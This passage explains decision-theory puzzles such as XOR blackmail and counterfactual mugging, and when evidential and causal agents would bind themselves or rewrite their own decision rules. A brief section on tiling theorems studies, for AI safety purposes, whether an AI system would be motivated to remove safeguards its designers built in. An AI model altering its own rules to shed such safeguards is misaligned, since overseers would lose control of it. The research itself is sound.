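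*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014, dated 2015 in later papers) calls the result "Evidential Blackmail". An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He demands $100 million from the agent if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

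The agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million, and pays. Before the message came, it expected the scandal to cost 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000. A policy of paying adds 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million to that expected loss. If the researcher had offered to sell the information instead, it would have been worth at most $600,000, even to an agent that could use it to avoid the whole loss.

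Soares and Levinstein replaced the scandal with termites and named the case "XOR Blackmail". They preferred it to the smoking lesion because it is immune to the tickle defence and does not require the agent to be uncertain about its own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares then used it in their paper on functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. An FDT agent refuses to pay because it reasons that outputting "pay" might change the circumstances in which the predictor sends the letter, but would not change whether there are termites.

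In the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky himself objects to the name, because people do not normally use "blackmail" for a case like this, where the predictor does not threaten an agent that refuses. He and Soares describe a case closer to ordinary blackmail, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish incriminating material, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. She starts it only if she predicts payment. EDT and CDT agents both pay once the program is running, and both would pay beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. Paying in this case prevents the damage, and a known policy of refusing prevents the threat, but neither is true in the termite case.

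### Whether the case refutes EDT

Soares and Levinstein think cases like this show that EDT is "fatally flawed". They consider the correlation between paying and having a sound house spurious, and hold that a rational agent should ask how the world depends on its acts. They think the case confirms Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In the 2017 abstract, they wrote that EDT and CDT both face "fatal counterexamples". They dropped "fatal" from the abstract when the paper appeared under the same title in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

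In its announcement of the 2017 version, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, claims that the modifications that let an EDT agent smoke in the smoking lesion problem do not stop it from paying in XOR blackmail (MIRI 2017). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two of these modifications fail. The tickle defence fails because an agent that knows its own desires perfectly still pays. Ratification, which Richard Jeffrey proposed, requires an agent to choose an act that still looks best when it supposes that it has decided on that act. This fails because the agent pays even when it knows that it is going to. As long as refusing has a probability above 0, the agent can condition on refusing, and the honest letter then implies termites.

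This argument relies on the predictor foreseeing the act itself. If she could detect only the agent's inclination, an agent that knew it was inclined to pay would infer from the letter that its house was sound. It could then refuse and save $1,000 without getting bad news.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to keep an EDT agent from paying is to make it assign credence 0 to paying, so that it has no such act to evaluate. They borrow James Joyce's complaint that EDT can hardly be the correct theory of rational choice if an EDT agent does well only when someone else works out the best act and convinces the agent that it will perform it. An irrevocable contract not to pay also reduces this credence to 0, but the agent can find the contract for itself using only EDT, provided it has the chance to do so before the letter arrives.

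Defenders of EDT can therefore answer that the case counts only against EDT without advance commitment. Before the letter arrives, EDT ranks refusing above paying, and an agent who can act on that ranking loses nothing to the predictor. Schwarz says nobody disputes that in the ordinary Newcomb problem it is wise to commit oneself before the prediction, if one can. Such a commitment would, in effect, turn one's later self into an automaton, and whether a free agent should act in the same way is a separate question. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, uses the example of an ordinary threat to reveal an embarrassing secret. It suggests that FDT belongs to a different subject from EDT and CDT, which one might call "commitment theory", and so is not their rival.

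The defence has more trouble with an agent who knows nothing of the predictor until her letter arrives. Under EDT, she should pay, and a contract she could have signed the day before doesn't help her now. Someone who judges acts by the evidence available at the time, as Ahmed and Price do, can accept this result, because every letter-holder who pays loses $1,000 and every letter-holder who refuses loses $1,000,000. A critic will compare all owners, with and without letters, and find that those disposed to pay are $990 worse off on average. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, tries to avoid the result by appealing to the agent's uncertainty about whether she is the real recipient or the predictor's simulation of one.

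Isaacs and Levinstein side with the critics, although they think their Torture case makes the point better because it needs no exotic predictor. Their contrast between Torture and Optional Newcomb also distinguishes the two payments an EDT agent might make here. The agent might pay up to $990 for a contract that restrains a later choice it already regards as a mistake, whereas the $1,000 it sends the predictor buys only the news.

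## Counterfactual mugging: how the timing of the commitment decides what is paid

In counterfactual mugging, a case from Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an EDT agent refuses to pay, although it would earlier have bound itself to pay. The reverse happens in XOR blackmail, where the agent makes a payment that it would earlier have bound itself to refuse.

An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows nothing of this until she tells it that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

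Judged by the credences the agent would have had before the toss, with a predictor who never errs,

EU(policy of paying) = 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

EU(policy of refusing) = 0.

Once the agent knows about the tails,

EU(pay | tails) = −100 and EU(refuse | tails) = 0,

so an EDT agent keeps its $100, and so does a CDT agent. If the predictor plays this game once with each of 10,000 agents, about half of them will see tails. If they are all payers, they gain about $49.5 million between them, while 10,000 refusers gain nothing. Yet every payer she asks for money ends up $100 poorer than every refuser she asks.

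Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. If she is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying is worth $4,900 and a policy of refusing is worth $50.

Nesov adds two conditions to remove the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. The coin is also deterministic, so even if reality has many parallel branches, it lands tails in nearly all of them. This second condition is meant to keep the agent from paying for the sake of branches where the coin lands heads.

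A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar version. Two tickets remain in a $10,000 lottery, and a neighbour buys one for $100 on behalf of a friend who is out. The ticket loses, and the neighbour asks the friend for his $100 back. Many people would pay, and another commenter points out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when the neighbour bought it. But the friend also wants to stay on good terms with the neighbour and to encourage such favours. It is also unclear whether the neighbour would have withheld the prize from someone who would not have repaid him. Nesov's conditions remove both complications, so that only the coin and the prediction matter.

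### A reward that depends on the other side of the coin

Unlike in transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail, the agent's policy in counterfactual mugging is not evidence about what it will observe, because the coin has an even chance of landing tails whether the agent's policy is to pay or refuse. The best policy differs from the best act because what the agent receives after heads depends on what its policy prescribes after tails. This violates the other condition needed for choosing acts one at a time to give the best policy.

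The same dependence can arise without coin tosses or strange offers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example with two card players. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is scored so that it is best for him to state his true belief. He is in another room and cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

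Suppose that high and low cards are equally likely and that Alice has drawn a low one. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. If she always hides her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses $0.25 whatever she has drawn. Before the draw, her expected loss is $0.50 if she shows low cards and $0.25 if she always hides her card. Once she knows her card is low, however, hiding it would mean losing 25 cents to save 75 cents in a situation that she knows has not come about, so an EDT agent in her position shows it.

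### Who receives the gain

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems by who benefits when an agent ignores what it has learned. His example of an "all-upside" problem is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. An agent that does so will take both boxes, and a predictor who understands this will leave the opaque box empty. An agent that one-boxes without using its knowledge of the prediction gets the million. The agent that makes the choice benefits from it in the same situation in which it chooses.

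Demski calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". The agent that pays loses $100, and the $10,000 goes to a version of itself that saw heads, which the agent no longer believes is actual.

A commenter under the post replies that the gain goes to a different possible self in both problems. The commenter says the problems differ because an agent that chose differently in Agent Simulates Predictor would not have been in that situation at all, while in counterfactual mugging the agent faces the same coin whether or not it pays. Demski largely agrees, saying that an all-upside commitment rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, whereas a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

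Counterfactual mugging is a harder test than transparent Newcomb for anyone who thinks the agent should stick to the best policy. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind still gets $1 million. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays the $100 gets nothing in return, and no world that it still considers possible is better because it paid.

The case for paying also depends on the prior. In XOR blackmail, refusing is the better policy for any agent that is not already certain of termites, so agents with very different priors would agree to bind themselves to refuse. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose prior credence in heads is h values a policy of paying at

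10,000h − 100(1 − h),

which is positive only if h is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that started out surer than that of tails would not want to be a payer. Demski says much the same about a predictor whose reward was very improbable from the start, calling her "a cheapskate not worth dealing with". An agent that has seen tails now has h = 0. To reach the verdict that it should pay, it has to evaluate its policy by credences that it no longer holds, and it needs some reason for choosing one earlier set of credences over another.

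Another commenter under Demski's post thinks that the wish for consistency provides this reason. An agent that follows ordinary expected utility theory would accept an offer to turn itself today into an agent that will pay tomorrow. The commenter concludes that an agent that wants its later choices to match its present preferences must become fully updateless. But the offer concerns tomorrow's coin, which the agent has not yet seen. The argument therefore shows that the agent should ignore what it learns after the modification, but not what it should do about a coin whose result it already knows.

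### Binding at three different times

Nesov's example of binding is a contract with a third party, under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay the predictor. The contract works like the deposit in transparent Newcomb and makes even an ordinary EDT agent pay. An agent could achieve the same thing by replacing its decision rule, but whether it would want to depends on when it gets the chance.

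Suppose the predictor scans the agent and bases her prediction on the scan, and the agent later learns how the coin landed. For each stage, the table shows whether the decision rule the agent adopts then (its successor) pays if the coin landed tails.

| When the agent modifies itself | Successor chosen by CDT | Successor chosen by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Pays | Pays |
| After the prediction, before learning the result of the toss | Refuses | Pays |
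| After learning that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses |

LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory gives the same answers for agents that can make a one-off commitment. The entry assumes that the agent assigns zero probability to being the simulation that the predictor uses to make the prediction.

Before the scan, the modification is worth $4,950 under both CDT and EDT, because becoming a payer will cause the predictor to expect payment and is also evidence that she will expect it. An agent of either kind would pay any amount less than that for the modification.

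After the scan, a CDT agent takes the prediction as fixed. Let q be its credence that the predictor expects it to pay. The agent expects to get 0.5 × 10,000q − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000q − 50 dollars if it modifies itself and 5,000q dollars if it does not. Whatever q is, the agent expects to lose $50 by modifying itself, so it declines even if the modification is free.

An EDT agent treats the modification as evidence about the prediction, as it treated the contract in transparent Newcomb. With a perfect predictor, modifying itself to pay is worth $4,950 and staying unmodified is worth nothing, the same values as before the scan.

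Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory), considers an agent that has already made itself updateless when the predictor approaches and says that she made her prediction before the agent modified itself. Son-of-CDT refuses to pay, because becoming updateless cannot have caused the prediction. Son-of-EDT can still have a reason to pay, because becoming updateless was evidence of what she had predicted. Each successor follows the policy that its parent would have chosen when it modified itself, and only the EDT parent counted its choice as evidence about past predictions.

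The EDT agent's answer depends on its taking the modification as evidence about the prediction. LessWrong's entry warns that this is a questionable assumption, which people usually build into the problem. EDT does not guarantee it. The connection need not be strong, however. Let a be the agent's credence that the predictor expects payment if it modifies itself, and b the same credence if it does not. Modifying itself is better whenever

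5,000(a − b) > 50,

so a difference of just over one percentage point is enough. As in transparent Newcomb, an agent that already knew the prediction would have a = b and would refuse.

### When it becomes too late

For a CDT agent, the opportunity to commit ends when the predictor has what she needs to make her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If a CDT agent can modify itself before the copying, it will become a cooperator, because the copy will then be one too. If it can do so only after the copying, each of the two agents will leave itself unchanged, because neither can affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent's successor does well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after the modification but continues to do badly in those that began before it.

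They think this limitation could be expensive. In their Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can modify itself after he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent declines because it cannot change what he will infer from the old code. On one way of drawing the causal graph, it would pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

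An EDT agent can see the modification as good news. If it makes itself an agent that refuses, then the researcher, who can predict this from the original code, will very probably have foreseen it and will keep the virus to himself. Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT "suffers from similar instability under self-modification", but an EDT agent also has longer to act on that instability. Its opportunity lasts until it learns something that breaks the connection between its choice and the reward, such as the result of the toss. Even if the coin was tossed long ago, the agent can still act while it gives heads a credence of 0.5.

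The agent does not have to know about this particular predictor in advance, either. Nesov stipulates that the agent has not heard of the game before the coin lands, so it cannot have made a commitment specific to this game beforehand. Stastny describes a more general commitment, in which an agent resolves to treat every problem as it would have wanted to commit to treating it, had it known about the problem when it made the resolution. An EDT agent that made this resolution last year will pay a predictor it meets for the first time today, as long as it did not already know how her coin had landed when it made the resolution.

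A general commitment can also cost money. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Suppose an agent is sure to meet one of the two, and No-mega rewards only those who would refuse while knowing nothing about No-mega. If the chance of meeting No-mega is r, the expected value of being a payer is $4,950(1 − r), and that of being a refuser is $10,000r. The agent should become a payer only if r is below about 33%. After an unmodified EDT agent has met the first predictor and seen tails, this calculation no longer gives it a reason to pay.

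### After the coin has landed tails

Suppose an EDT agent learns that the coin landed tails, and only then gets the chance to modify itself to pay. Modifying itself would still be evidence that the predictor expected payment, and so that the agent would have received $10,000 had the coin landed heads. But the agent's credence in heads is now 0 whether or not it modifies itself, so this evidence adds nothing to its expected utility. If the new rule covers this toss, adopting it would cost the agent $100, so the agent would refuse even if the modification itself were free.

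The agent does have a reason to bind itself for later tosses if it expects the predictor to return with a new coin, because being a payer for that toss is worth $4,950 in expectation. Its best plan is to keep the $100 today and adopt a rule that makes it pay from tomorrow. If the only available rule also covered today's toss, the agent would accept it provided it put the chance of another such game above about 2%, since 0.02 × $4,950 is $99. It would then be paying $100 today for money it might still receive. Nesov rules out this reason for paying by stipulating that the offer is unique.

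Stastny applies this to an agent "born into" the problem, which meets the predictor before it has had any chance to modify itself. Becoming son-of-EDT at that point gives it no reason to pay for the toss it already knows about, though whether it should pay on other grounds remains open. A harder variant replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, which the agent could in principle have worked out before anyone asked it for money.

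## When an evidential agent prefers to change its own decision rule

One general argument explains why an EDT agent would bind itself in transparent Newcomb, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, and when it would have no reason to do so.

### The general argument

An EDT agent that does nothing to bind itself will still react in some way to every observation it might make, so it will carry out some policy. Call this policy s. In transparent Newcomb, s is "take both boxes whatever they hold". Now suppose the agent can bind itself to any policy. Since s is one of the options, the best option cannot be worse than s:

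max EU(π) ≥ EU(s),

where the maximum is over all policies and the expected utilities use the agent's present credences. If some policy is strictly better than s, the agent binds itself to the best one. If none is, it is indifferent. The agent does not need to know exactly what it would do if left free. If it is unsure, the value of staying free is an average over the policies it might carry out, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

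Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that updates on its observations, but that the reverse is not always possible.

The inequality ranks policies, but the agent has to choose between acts, namely binding itself to some π and staying free. The ranking of policies carries over to these acts under three conditions:

- Binding is free. If it costs c, the agent binds itself only when the best policy beats s by more than c.
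- The world responds only to the policy. A predictor treats an agent bound to π exactly as she treats an agent that would have followed π anyway, and does not, for example, fine people for signing contracts.
- The choice to bind carries no further news. When the agent learns that it has bound itself to π, it learns no more about the world than it would from learning that π is its policy.

### When binding gains nothing

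The difference in value between a policy π and s is the sum of two parts:

EU(π) − EU(s) = Σ [P(x | π) − P(x | s)] × EU(s | x) + Σ P(x | π) × [EU(π | x) − EU(s | x)].

The first sum is what the agent gains because π changes the probabilities of the observations x, with each observation valued under s. The second sum is what the agent gains from having better prospects under π than under s after an observation.

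Updating and planning ahead agree if two assumptions hold. The first is that the policy does not affect how likely each observation is, which makes the first sum zero. The second is that the agent's prospects after x depend only on the act it performs there. In that case no term in the second sum can be positive, because an EDT agent that has not bound itself already performs the best act at every x. Under both assumptions, no policy is better than s, so the agent gains nothing by binding itself.

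Whenever binding benefits the agent, at least one of these two assumptions must be false. The table breaks down the value of binding in the cases already described.

| Problem | Gain from changing which observations are likely | Gain after the observations | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb (99% predictor) | +$980,000 | −$990 | $979,010 |
| Arntzenius's baseball bets (one game) | +$2.40 | −$1.00 | $1.40 |
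| XOR blackmail (1% chance of termites) | −$979,020 | +$980,010 | $990 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | +$4,950 | $4,950 |

In transparent Newcomb and the baseball bets, the whole gain comes from changing what the agent is likely to observe, and the agent gives up a little afterwards. In counterfactual mugging, the whole gain comes from better prospects after heads.

XOR blackmail violates both suppositions. An agent that refuses to pay will probably receive no letter. Receiving no letter means termites for an agent that pays, so by that agent's valuation, refusing makes a terrible observation much more likely. But for an agent that refuses, it means that the house is sound. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net expected gain of $990 from refusing.

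*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) uses a similar decomposition to work out when an updateless agent acts as if it had updated. In its example, a predictor tosses a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. On heads the predictor asks for $10, and on tails she may give the agent $100. If the reward depends on what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the reward instead depends on the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the tosses were. So an updateless agent ignores the practice tosses only when the predictor also ignores them in deciding the reward.

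### Self-recommending rules

Brian Skyrms raised the general question in 1982. He called a sequence of decision problems a "world", and observed that choosing a decision theory for that world is itself a decision problem. A rule applied to this problem might recommend itself or a rule that conflicts with it.

Meacham's test of self-recommendation, which EDT fails in transparent Newcomb, makes this precise. The test uses one fixed set of credences and utilities to compare what he calls comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts. For EDT, the test compares EU(s) with max EU(π), with strategies in place of policies.

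An agent can fail this test without meeting a predictor. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more adds to her utility, so a CDT agent accepts them all and ends up with −9. An EDT agent does the same if it thinks each choice is no evidence about the others. Taking only the first hundred pieces would give her almost 1.

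Meacham finds that, in the cases he considers, EDT and CDT both become self-recommending if agents can bind themselves, because the agent's own strategy then includes the binding. This result depends on binding being free. If a contract in transparent Newcomb cost $5,000, EDT would still rank the strategy of taking one box without a contract $5,000 above its own.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne infer that such cases reveal no fault in standard decision theory, because the trouble is that the agent cannot bind itself. Meacham disagrees, arguing that letting the agent bind itself creates a different problem, and that good results there do not excuse bad results in the original. He compares this with an attempt to defend CDT in Death in Damascus, where a man must choose between two cities and Death, having predicted his choice, is very probably waiting in the one he picks. If the man can toss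 a coin that Death cannot predict, his chance of survival rises from almost nothing to 50%, but only because he now faces a different problem. Meacham would excuse a rule for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. He does not excuse EDT, because a rule that tells agents to do what they would originally have bound themselves to do avoids these bad results without any binding.

This dispute is about whether EDT is the right theory of rational choice. Both sides accept that an EDT agent would bind itself if it could.

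### Why choosing a policy is not enough

An EDT agent cannot get the benefits of binding itself just by comparing policies at the moment of choice. Once it has seen a full box, policies that take both boxes in that case come out $1,000 ahead, just as the act of taking both does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent will act as it would have committed itself to act only if it both chooses a policy and stops conditioning on its observations. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which comparing policies instead of acts would change the choice of an agent that has already conditioned.

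Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reach a similar result for agents that alternate between acting and observing. They define two kinds of sequential EDT agent, both of which predict their next observation by conditioning on everything that has happened so far. An action-evidential agent also conditions on its next act, and a policy-evidential agent on its whole policy from then on. Both recalculate after each observation, and can adopt only a time-consistent policy, meaning one they would still want to follow at every later step.

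One test of these agents is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent first decides whether to look inside the opaque box. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the box is full, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
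| Do not look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Do not look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In this model, the decision to look is not evidence about the contents, so an action-evidential agent that plans to look gives each possibility a weight of one half. The policy-evidential agent already counts its later one-boxing as evidence of a full box, so it values looking and then taking one box at $990,000, and it values no other policy more highly. But it cannot adopt that policy, because after seeing the million it would value taking both boxes $1,000 more than taking one. It therefore declines to look, as does the action-evidential agent.

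The two agents behave differently in a case about a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet cats. Each agent can give up 4 units of utility to have a doctor cure it, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten. It would not pet the kitten, since petting would be evidence of infection. Even before a kitten appears, the policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would not pet one as evidence that it is healthy. It values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it skips. The action-evidential agent values skipping at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor.

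This contrast depends on a second choice that the model gives to an agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten. The choice affects nothing, but it still counts as evidence in the policy-evidential calculation. Without that choice, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and both agents would go to the doctor.

### When the choice of rule is itself news

The general argument assumes that binding oneself to a policy reveals nothing beyond the policy itself. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski describes robots for which this is false. Half are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100.

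The robots know all this, but they do not know which type they are. Each uses its utility function to calculate the value of an act, but the part that holds its beliefs cannot access that function or observe the calculation. A robot can therefore learn its type only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

A CDT smoke-lover smokes, because smoking does not affect what the hunter does. EDT smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke. If all of them smoked and the other robots did not, smoking would prove that a robot was on the list, so a smoke-lover would value smoking at −90 and abstaining at 0. But if robots of both types smoked only as a rare random experiment, smoking would not be evidence that a robot was on the list, and smoke-lovers would start choosing to smoke. In equilibrium, they smoke slightly more often than the experimental rate. When the two types are equally common, smoke-lovers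 smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, according to a formula that a commenter derives under the post.

A robot might try to escape by binding itself to the policy "smoke if I am a smoke-lover". If having this policy were no evidence of a robot's type, a smoke-lover would value it at

0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45,

compared with −50 for never smoking. But a robot of the other type values the same policy at 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5. It thinks it may well be a smoke-lover that would then go on to smoke, and by its own utility function smoking is a cost. It therefore prefers not to adopt the policy. If only smoke-lovers adopt it, adopting it proves that a robot is on the hunter's list, and its value to a smoke-lover falls to −90.

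Demski makes a similar point in reply to a commenter who suggested that both types could turn themselves into CDT agents. A robot that dislikes smoking would rather write that dislike into its successor, but doing so would also reveal its type. Demski defines updateless EDT as the result of asking an EDT agent to choose a policy as soon as it is born. This does not help either, because these robots never know little enough for the choice to be harmless.

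The example shows that the condition can fail, but only for an unusual kind of agent. Demski admits that the robots are badly designed. One commenter thinks that updateless EDT and updateless CDT would agree for any agent that could observe its own internal state just before deciding, which Demski finds plausible but not obvious. Another objects that, in the calculation, a smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover but still values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. The commenter argues that if it used the utilities it would have in each case, its act would no longer be evidence about its utility function and the problem would disappear.

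### Binding when another instance has already chosen

In the retro-blackmail case, an EDT agent modifies itself to refuse payment because its choice is evidence about what another instance of its program would do. To predict whether the agent will pay, the researcher works out whether an instance running the original code would modify itself to refuse. If it would, he doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing. If it wouldn't, he releases the virus, and the agent then pays $100 million unless it has modified itself, in which case it refuses and loses $150 million.

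Let a be the agent's credence that the instance binds itself if the agent does, and b its credence that the instance binds itself if the agent stays free. In millions of dollars,

EU(bind) = −150(1 − a) and EU(stay free) = −100(1 − b).

A CDT agent treats the instance's choice as independent of its own, so a = b. Binding then costs it 50(1 − a) million dollars. If the agent is sure the instance would stay free, the cost is $50 million, so it might pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

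An EDT agent knows that the instance runs the same code and faces the same choice, so a is close to 1 and b is close to 0. Binding is then worth almost $100 million to it. Binding can be better even if the match is imperfect. If the instance does what the agent does with probability r, whichever option the agent chooses, binding is better when 150(1 − r) < 100r, or r > 0.6.

Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that lets an agent reason that the instance will reach the same conclusion it does. They contrast this with CDT, but an EDT agent can already reason in much the same way by treating its own choice as evidence about the instance's.

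### Whether the instability of CDT carries over

Soares and Fallenstein claim that EDT is unstable under self-modification "for similar reasons" to CDT, but they argue in detail only for CDT. They use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted. A CDT agent's optimization target changes over time, even though its preferences stay the same, because what its actions can cause changes.

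Their example is the prisoner's dilemma in which a CDT agent would turn itself into a cooperator before the copying but not after it.

An EDT agent has no reason to modify itself in this example. It will learn nothing relevant before it acts, so both before and after the copying it expects to cooperate anyway.

The claim therefore holds for EDT, but for a different reason. An EDT agent changes its ranking only when it learns something that alters what its acts are evidence for, while a CDT agent can change its ranking without learning anything new.

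Soares and Fallenstein find it troubling that a CDT agent may resist an improvement it would have welcomed earlier. The same is true of an EDT agent, which resists such an improvement once it holds the termite letter.

### Agents that leave their own rule in place

Demski and colleagues instead ask which agents would not want to change themselves. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if agents with it are not motivated to alter it. They study this for AI safety, because a designer who builds safeguards into an AI system needs to know that the system will not later remove them. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

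The simplest theorem concerns updateless EDT (UDT 1.1). It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then voluntarily does whatever the modification would have forced it to do. Because the world is fair, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

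This proof fails for ordinary EDT. Before facing transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent also assigns a value of $990,010 to the policy of taking one box when it sees the million. But if it only pretended to bind itself, it would take both boxes once it had looked. The updateless agent uses the same credences to judge the policy before and after looking, so it follows the policy without being forced to.

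Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, whereas a realistic agent has to trust later decisions that it cannot yet predict. They turn to Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time without updating. Because such an agent can fail to coordinate its choices, it might want to turn itself into one that chooses whole policies. Their second theorem rules this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's acts at least as good as its own act. They concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

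Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own procedure instead. It relies on five assumptions:

- A modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Modifying itself is worth the same as pretending to do so and then performing the forced act anyway.
- The agent knows that it will choose whichever act has the highest expected utility, though not which act that will be.
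- It is certain that the best response to an observation, judged alone, is also part of the best pair of responses to that observation and another.
- It expects a response picked out as part of the best pair to be worth at least as much as that pair is actually worth.

Given these assumptions, an agent following UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider the limits on modification severe but expect others could relax them. They are also uneasy about the last assumption, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move.

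All three theorems allow an updateless agent to be indifferent to rewriting itself, so it might still do so if the new rule led to the same behaviour and the change had no downside. None of the theorems holds in a world that breaks the fairness assumptions, since any agent could have a reason to change its decision rule if it would be punished for keeping it.

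## What the modified agent does with its correlations

An EDT agent that rewrites itself must decide how its successor will treat other agents whose choices resemble its own. This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where the agent cooperates as long as it does not know the copy's move and defects once it learns that move.

### Learning the copy's move

Suppose the other prisoner is a near copy that makes the same choice as the agent 99% of the time. With the earlier payoffs, the expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Cooperating has an expected value of $990,000 and defecting $11,000, so the agent cooperates.

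Now suppose that before either prisoner chooses, a warder who is never wrong tells each what the other will do. Whatever the agent hears, defecting pays $1,000 more, so it defects. Taking both boxes in transparent Newcomb pays $1,000 more in the same way. The copy very probably defects too, so an agent that expects the warder to visit has an expected payoff of $11,000.

If the agent can commit before the visit to cooperate no matter what it hears, doing so is strong evidence that the copy has committed too. As long as the 99% match extends to these commitments, committing before the visit is worth $979,000. Committing after the visit would cost the agent $1,000.

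Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a similar game with 20 players who think alike. Each can either give $2 to every other player or take $5 for itself. If they all give, each gets $38, and if they all take, each gets $5. Under EDT, a player should give if giving raises the number of other givers it expects by more than 2.5. But on the way to post its answer, each player meets a postal worker, whose reports are almost always right, and who says that 18of the other 19 will take. The player's own choice then hardly changes how many givers it expects. It would get $2 by giving and $7 by taking, so it takes, as does almost everyone else. Taking would also have paid $5 more if the postal worker had reported 19 givers.

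The report is useful to each player who hears it but bad for the group. If a player had committed to giving while still at home, it could have expected better news at the post office. Oesterheld concludes that agents who take such correlations into account would precommit to being updateless about everything they learn afterwards.

This requires the other players to make the same commitment for similar reasons. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a LessWrong post about cooperating in this way with distant agents, gives as one condition that all the agents be in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to commit. One commenter is not convinced that they would be, and thinks much of the idea's practical importance depends on whether they would.

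### Old and new correlations

An agent's choices can correlate with those of different agents at different times, and calling its successor "updateless" does not specify which of these correlations the successor should act on. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that son-of-EDT acts on the correlations its parent had when the parent modified itself and ignores any that it acquires later.

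His model measures a correlation by how much one agent's choice tells it about another's. For an agent Alice, let

d(Bob | Alice) = P(Bob helps | Alice helps) − P(Bob helps | Alice does not help),

where the probabilities are Alice's. If d is 1, she regards her choice as settling his, and if it is 0, her choice tells her nothing about his.

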